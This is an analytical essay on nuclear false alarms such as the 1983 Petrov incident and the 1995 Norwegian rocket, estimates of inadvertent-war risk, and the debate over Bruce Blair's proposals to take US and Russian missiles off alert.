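There is much less evidence on Moscow's false alarms. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one ICBM and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite warning center, told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system and that ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

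That account comes mainly from interviews Petrov gave years later. If it is right, the alarm stopped well below the political leadership. Blair did not name the case in his 2007 rebuttal, where he wrote only that alarms in Russia "were similarly fraught with confusion".

Blair gave much more weight to the rocket of January 25, 1995, and he and his colleagues opened their 1997 article with it. Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the Norwegian coast, from an area where an American submarine could have fired a missile able to drop eight warheads on Moscow. When its stages separated, it looked like several missiles. President Boris Yeltsin conferred with his advisers by telephone, and for the first time a Russian leader's nuclear briefcase was activated for an emergency. After about eight minutes, senior officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was an American scientific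 probe studying the northern lights. Norway had given notice weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people.

Blair and his co-authors wrote that the all-clear came a few minutes before the deadline for a response. Eight minutes would have used up all the time for detection and decision under the schedule Blair gave Congress that year. The article then followed the real incident with a fictional timeline, in which Yeltsin orders a launch and a Russian warhead destroys Washington less than 50 minutes after the probe takes off.

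It is uncertain how close the real Yeltsin came to firing. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) notes that he himself reported activating the mobile command system, which is good evidence that the alarm reached him, but not that he or his advisers seriously considered firing. A single rocket could not have disarmed Russia, and relations with Washington were friendly, but an attack meant to kill the leadership might well begin with one submarine missile. The incident shows that an alarm over a harmless launch reached a head of state with only minutes left, which had never happened in the United States during the Cold War. The fictional part of the timeline depends on a decision for which there is no evidence.

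### What a near miss can prove

Each of these alarms ended without a launch, which defenders of the system take as evidence that its safeguards work. Claims of a near miss were "greatly exaggerated", according to a commentary on the defense news site Warrior Maven that relies on Hart and Goldwater. That is fair for the American cases. Bomber crews started their engines, but a nuclear attack would have required several more steps, and nobody took the later ones.

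But four successes are a small sample. A safeguard that failed half the time would still work four times in a row about once in sixteen tries. The last safeguard is a president deciding whether to believe the warning. No American president faced that decision in those years, and a Russian president faced it perhaps once, in 1995. The alarms are therefore good evidence that false warnings occur and that duty officers usually catch them, but not that a president would.

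Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the same incidents, added that lucky circumstances may have helped. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false display, or if relations had been worse, the officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers. Soviet officers might then have seen the American alert and reacted to it. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction in 1980, a defense official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

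### Putting a number on the risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"*, explain a model that tries to quantify the danger of inadvertent war. The model treats such a war as a chain of three events: a false signal occurs, officers pass it up to the leaders, and a leader orders a launch. It estimates how often the first two happen and multiplies that by the chance of the third, separately for calm periods and for crises. Several of the model's rules about how NORAD judges a warning come from Blair's 1993 book.

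The estimate for the third event is the weakest part of the model. Barrett and colleagues found only one alarm in either country that had reached a leader, the one caused by the Norwegian rocket. They first treated every probability of launch from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for that leader's decision not to launch. If *p* is the chance that a leader launches, the adjusted distribution is 2(1 − *p*), with an average of one third.

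One such alarm in the 37 years the model covers, multiplied by a one-third chance that leaders would launch in response, gives a risk of about 0.9 percent a year. This rough calculation leaves out crises and much else in the full model, but it shows how much the risk depends on the one-third figure, which comes mostly from the starting assumption. If leaders would launch in only one such alarm in a hundred, which nothing in the historical record rules out, the annual risk would be about 0.03 percent.

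Small annual risks add up over time. If the yearly risk is a constant *r*, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over 30 years, that is about 26 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent and about 3 percent if it is 0.1 percent. The absence of a mistaken launch so far does little to show which rate is closer to the truth. The chance of getting from 1979 to Blair's death in 2020 without one would have been about 66 percent at the higher rate and 96 percent at the lower.

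In 2007 Blair called the risk "non-negligible in peacetime" and expected it to "spike upwards" in a confrontation between the United States and Russia. He had explained why in his 1993 book, which Barrett and colleagues quote. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In calm times intelligence suggested that the enemy did not intend to attack, so a false alarm reached high confidence only if satellites and radars were both wrong. In a crisis intelligence might already suggest that an attack was coming, and one faulty sensor was then enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

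During the false alarm on the night of October 3, 1979, the duty officer waited because only one radar had reported a missile. Under the crisis rule, that report and the intelligence warnings together could have met NORAD's standard.

This is the most persuasive part of Blair's case on probability because it explains why a good peacetime record might not carry over to a crisis, but it also has the least data. Barrett and colleagues found no false alarm that had reached a leader during a US-Russian crisis, so their model allows the chance of a launch in those periods to be anything from 0 to 1.

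## Whether to take missiles off alert

If missiles took hours or days to prepare, a false alarm would be over before anyone could fire them. Blair spent years working out how to build in that delay. His opponents replied that the delay would tempt an enemy to attack.

### The case for keeping missiles ready

As a member of the American arms control delegation in the early 1970s, future defense secretary Harold Brown advised Henry Kissinger that an ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. An attack on silos succeeds only if the missiles are still inside when the warheads land, so a fair chance that they will already have been launched could be enough to deter it. Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser, also thought that launching under attack could strengthen deterrence,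 according to the National Security Archive.

This argument requires only doubt in the attacker's mind. Brown did not necessarily want a doctrine of launching on warning, and RAND analysts in 1975 favored developing the capability without announcing it. Even a capability as poor as the American one might deter an attack. A 1981 government report rated the chance of an assured launch under attack as "extremely low" if submarine missiles hit command posts and communications three and a half minutes after the first one broke the surface. The doubt could also be dangerous. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, warned that launch on warning might encourage either side to act rashly in a crisis.

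Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory argued against de-alerting before a Senate subcommittee in March 1998, on the same day that Blair testified. In *Statement On Nuclear Deterrence* (1998), she argued that a deterrent must either survive an attack or launch quickly enough to escape it. De-alerting rules out a quick launch, so any de-alerted weapon that cannot survive an attack becomes a more inviting target. She also warned that warheads removed from their missiles would be easier for thieves or saboteurs to reach, that crews who seldom practiced would make mistakes when they had to hurry, and that missiles that had been switched off might fail when restarted, as light bulbs do.

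Franklin Miller told the House Armed Services Committee in 2019 that an attack on the silos would take 400 to 800 warheads, too many for anyone to mistake it for a limited strike. That was between a quarter and a half of the 1,550 warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side to deploy. Without the silos, Miller argued, an enemy planner would have to target only Washington, Omaha and two submarine bases, since the bombers were not armed or on alert day to day.

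This is a good reason to have silos, but it does not depend on how fast the missiles can launch. An enemy would need just as many warheads to destroy 400 missiles that took a day to launch. Blair used the same reasoning to defend de-alerting in his Senate testimony, *Hearings on The Changing Strategic Landscape of Nuclear Policy* (1998), pointing out that only a massive attack on hundreds of silos could destroy immobilized Minutemen.

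By 2019 Blair was calling the argument misleading. He wrote that the 40 underground launch centers were even more vulnerable than the silos, and that without the three main bases the Air Force could not maintain the missiles for more than a day or so. That is also a problem for his earlier plan, because maintenance crews would have had to visit every silo to make the missiles ready again.

### What Blair proposed

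Blair and colleagues published a plan in 1997 to change Russian behavior. They believed Russia kept its missiles ready because it feared an American first strike, so they proposed that the United States act first and put away the warheads that most threatened Russian silos and command posts. These were the 500 warheads on MX missiles and the 400 high-yield W88s on submarines. Crews would also pin open the safety switches on about 500 Minuteman IIIs so that their engines could not ignite until someone entered each silo and removed the pin. Submarines would need at least 24 hours to prepare a launch, and most would stay out of range of Russia.

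Six submarines would remain hidden at sea, each with 24 missiles. The plan cut the load on each missile from eight warheads to four, which left 576 warheads on the six submarines. The three authors expected Russia to take similar steps in response and thought most of the work would take a year or two.

In his Senate testimony a few months later, Blair said any such measure had to lengthen launch preparations in fact, not just symbolically, allow adequate verification, and leave a core force that an attack could not destroy. His model posture had five submarines at sea with 480 warheads. Crews would keep the missiles' guidance sets on board but uninstalled, and reinstalling all 24 on a submarine would take about three days. The submarines would patrol many days' sailing from their targets, for instance in the southern hemisphere.

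One option for the Minutemen was to move the warheads from 300 missiles into nearby empty silos, one to a silo. Spreading them out would partly answer Bailey's objection that a few storage sites would make tempting targets, although she thought many sites would be very hard to guard. The plan would also have emptied only 250 silos, not quite enough to hold all the warheads.

Russia would have had more trouble with the third test. Under the 1997 plan, it would have kept 128 to 400 warheads on two hidden submarines and 9 to 18 on trucks in the field. That might be enough to deter an attack, but most of the warheads would have been on the two submarines, and Blair told Congress in 2019 that American forces already put Russian submarines at considerable risk. A Russian general could reasonably have seen the plan as unequal.

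Blair's later proposals relied more on eliminating weapons. In 2012 a Global Zero commission recommended a force of 900 warheads with no land-based ICBMs, as Physics Today reported in *Overhaul US and Russian nuclear forces, says report* (2012). In 2015 another Global Zero commission, led by General Cartwright, called on the United States and Russia to drop launch on warning immediately and stand down their alert forces in phases.

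The alternative nuclear policy that Blair published in 2018 and defended before the House committee in 2019 would scrap the Minutemen. Five or six new submarines, with three always at sea, would be enough. They would threaten only the half of the target list that covers leadership and war industry, about 450 aim points, and would not target enemy nuclear forces. Forty bombers would be kept off alert, with their weapons in storage, as insurance in case submarines became easier to find.

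| | 1997 plan | 1998 testimony | 2019 testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles | Safety switches pinned open | Pinned open, then further disabled if Russia did the same | Abolished |
| Submarines at sea | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Warheads aboard them | Up to 576 | 480 | About 384 |
| Main source of extra time | At least 24 hours to prepare a launch | About three days to refit guidance sets, plus the voyage | Command system able to work for months after an attack |

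The figure of 384 assumes that Blair's 640 deployed submarine warheads were spread evenly over five boats. That is fewer than the 450 aim points. To cover the rest, Blair estimated that conventional and cyber weapons could severely damage at least a third of the 450. This is optimistic for a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack, though 384 nuclear warheads would be a terrible threat on their own.

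Blair also wanted the United States to pledge no first use, meaning that it would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. Miller objected that allies relied on the American threat to answer a large conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, that some might build their own bombs if the United States withdrew that threat, and that Moscow and Beijing would not believe the pledge. Blair thought a universal pledge would ease the pressure on each side to strike first. The pledge would not by itself prevent a mistaken launch, because a president who acts on a false warning believes the enemy has already struck.

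### A race to re-alert

Bailey worried mainly that when relations turned bad, each government might start returning its weapons to readiness, or fear that the other had started. The first to finish would then have an incentive to strike. Miller made the same argument in 2019. He quoted a 2015 State Department fact sheet, which reported that the Obama administration had studied the question in detail and found that "further de-alerting would be destabilizing, not stabilizing".

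Blair replied in 1998 that winning the race would gain Russia very little. Even if Russia cheated and struck first, he argued, it could not find the submarines, so their 480 warheads would survive whether or not anyone noticed the violation in time. He added that Russia's ability to re-alert would shrink as its missiles wore out. That forecast was wrong. Miller testified that by 2019 Russia and China were fielding tens of new strategic missiles each year.

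The argument about the submarines does not depend on the forecast, but its strength does depend on what the weapons are for. Losing the Minutemen changes little if 480 warheads are enough to deter. But if the United States must be able to destroy most of Russia's forces, as its planners assumed, the side that re-alerts first gains a real advantage. A government might also re-alert to show resolve, as the Nixon administration did in 1973 with missiles that Blair helped operate.

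Blair's chapter in Hoover Press' *De-alerting Strategic Forces* raised the same objection to existing postures, arguing that they were already "prone to break-neck re-alerting during a crisis". That is fair, since submarines leave port and bombers load weapons when tension rises. But de-alerting would add hundreds of missiles to the forces that must be made ready.

In 2015, a group of American and Russian generals proposed a way around the problem. They argued, as quoted in Common Dreams (2015), that both countries could give up launch on warning without disabling any weapons, because both had forces designed to survive a first strike: "With no need to re-alert, there would be no re-alerting race." But outsiders cannot see a change of plans, and a president could reverse it in a crisis, just when it mattered.

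### Checking that missiles are off alert

Miller told the committee that years of government study had produced no way to be confident that a missile was off alert or had stayed off. Bailey said inspectors could hardly confirm that a switch was open, even with constant access. They could count warheads in storage but could not rule out hidden duplicates. In a crisis, Bailey added, the host country would probably treat inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their movements.

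Blair and his co-authors described some ways to verify that missiles were off alert. Satellites could count submarines in port, inspectors already had access to missiles under the START I treaty, and electronic seals could report by satellite if anyone replaced a part. They admitted that, without elaborate arrangements, neither country could tell how ready the other's submarines at sea were. In 1998 Blair suggested that submarines reveal their positions one at a time to show that they were far from their targets. With five at sea, the other four, carrying 384 warheads in total, would stay hidden.

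The measures that are easiest to check also tend to be the slowest to reverse. Removing warheads is visible from space and takes weeks to undo, which is good for safety but makes cheating by the other side more dangerous. A pin in a switch can be removed in hours and is nearly impossible to monitor. Blair's best answer again relied on the forces that would survive an attack. If a country that cheated still could not disarm the United States, verification would not have to be perfect. This argument works better for the country with more submarines at sea, so Russia would have needed stricter verification than the United States.

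### General Ralston's objection

General Joseph Ralston, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised a different problem in a July 1997 paper for Blair and former senator Sam Nunn. He wrote, "De-alerting extends launch time, but does not reduce need to 'launch on warning'." A president who doubted that a launch order would get through after the first explosions would still want to send it beforehand, even if crews then needed a day to carry it out.

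Blair quoted Ralston in 2007 as further evidence of how much pressure a weak command system puts on a president. But the passage is also an objection to Blair's remedy, because making missiles slower to launch does not make the president or the communications any safer.

A delay would still help if the alarm were false. No warheads would land, so the president would be alive and in contact with the forces, and would have hours to cancel a hasty order. De-alerting would in effect make missiles recallable, as bombers are. The cancellation would have to reach every crew, though, and Russia might see the preparations and begin its own.

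The delay would also give crews time to check for themselves whether an attack had happened. After the 1997 article appeared, General Eugene Habiger, then head of Strategic Command, invited its authors to Omaha for two days to argue with them. Von Hippel recalled that Feiveson asked their escort, a former submarine commander, whether he would have launched if ordered to. The officer said that he would first put up an antenna to see whether baseball games were still being played. Habiger heard about this and had him answer again the next morning, standing at attention, and the officer said, "I would launch, yes sir!"

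Blair's later emphasis on command and control is a more direct answer to Ralston. In 2019 he wanted the command system to last for months, as submarines can, and proposed raising annual spending on it from $8 billion to perhaps $12 billion or more. The money would protect communications and the president's successors. Blair did not want to give generals advance authority to fire instead. A president who trusted this system could wait for proof of an attack, whether or not the missiles were on alert.

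In principle that removes the pressure Ralston described. It is less certain that anyone can build such a system. The Reagan administration also wanted a command system that could survive and endure, a goal the National Security Archive calls "nearly Sisyphean". After the investments of the 1980s, Blair still expected the system to fail within a day. But Reagan's planners wanted to direct a long nuclear war, while Blair wanted only a minimal network that could keep a leader informed and get an order to a few submarines. He called this "daunting but feasible", which seems fair.

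The order of the steps matters. If the United States abolished its ICBMs before repairing the command system, an enemy could hope to paralyze the whole deterrent by striking a few places, which is close to what Miller feared.

### What governments have done

The largest stand-down took place in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. At the end of September, on the advice of General George Lee Butler, President George H. W. Bush took the strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman IIs and the missiles on 10 Poseidon submarines. The order took only a few days to carry out. A week later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would deactivate more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines and keep his bombers at low readiness.

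Blair and his colleagues saw this as proof that leaders could act quickly and without a treaty. Bailey pointed out that the Minuteman IIs were due for destruction anyway, so by taking them off alert the United States gave up nothing it had planned to keep. But the bombers stayed in service and off alert, which makes them the better precedent. Other missiles stayed on alert throughout, however, so 1991 did not test a fully de-alerted force.

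Russia matched the American cuts in alert forces, but Miller testified that it began rebuilding its short-range nuclear weapons in the late 1990s despite its pledges. He thought this showed that Moscow would not reciprocate.

The 1994 Clinton-Yeltsin missile targeting agreement failed Blair's first test. He judged its military significance "negligible" and wrote that it did not add a single second to the time needed for launch. American crews already entered a war plan, which set each missile's target, as part of the launch procedure. A Russian missile fired by accident without a target would have reverted to its wartime target.

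George W. Bush had campaigned on taking weapons off high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture. The National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon. Another, simpler explanation in Obama's case is that his administration studied de-alerting and concluded that it would make a crisis more dangerous.

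The United States can still launch on warning, and Russia appears to have kept a similar option. It has become much harder politically for the two countries to change this together. In slides titled *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), Matthew Bunn of Harvard notes that Washington and Moscow have cut off almost all dialogue. Blair's plans relied on treaty inspections to show that missiles were off alert, and no treaty has provided for such inspections since New START expired.

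China has more than tripled its nuclear force, according to Bunn, and has no strategic dialogue or arms control agreement with the United States. A larger force cannot necessarily fire faster. But Blair told the Senate in 1998 that China was increasingly likely to raise the readiness of its missiles, and he hoped that joint American and Russian de-alerting would create a taboo against doing so.
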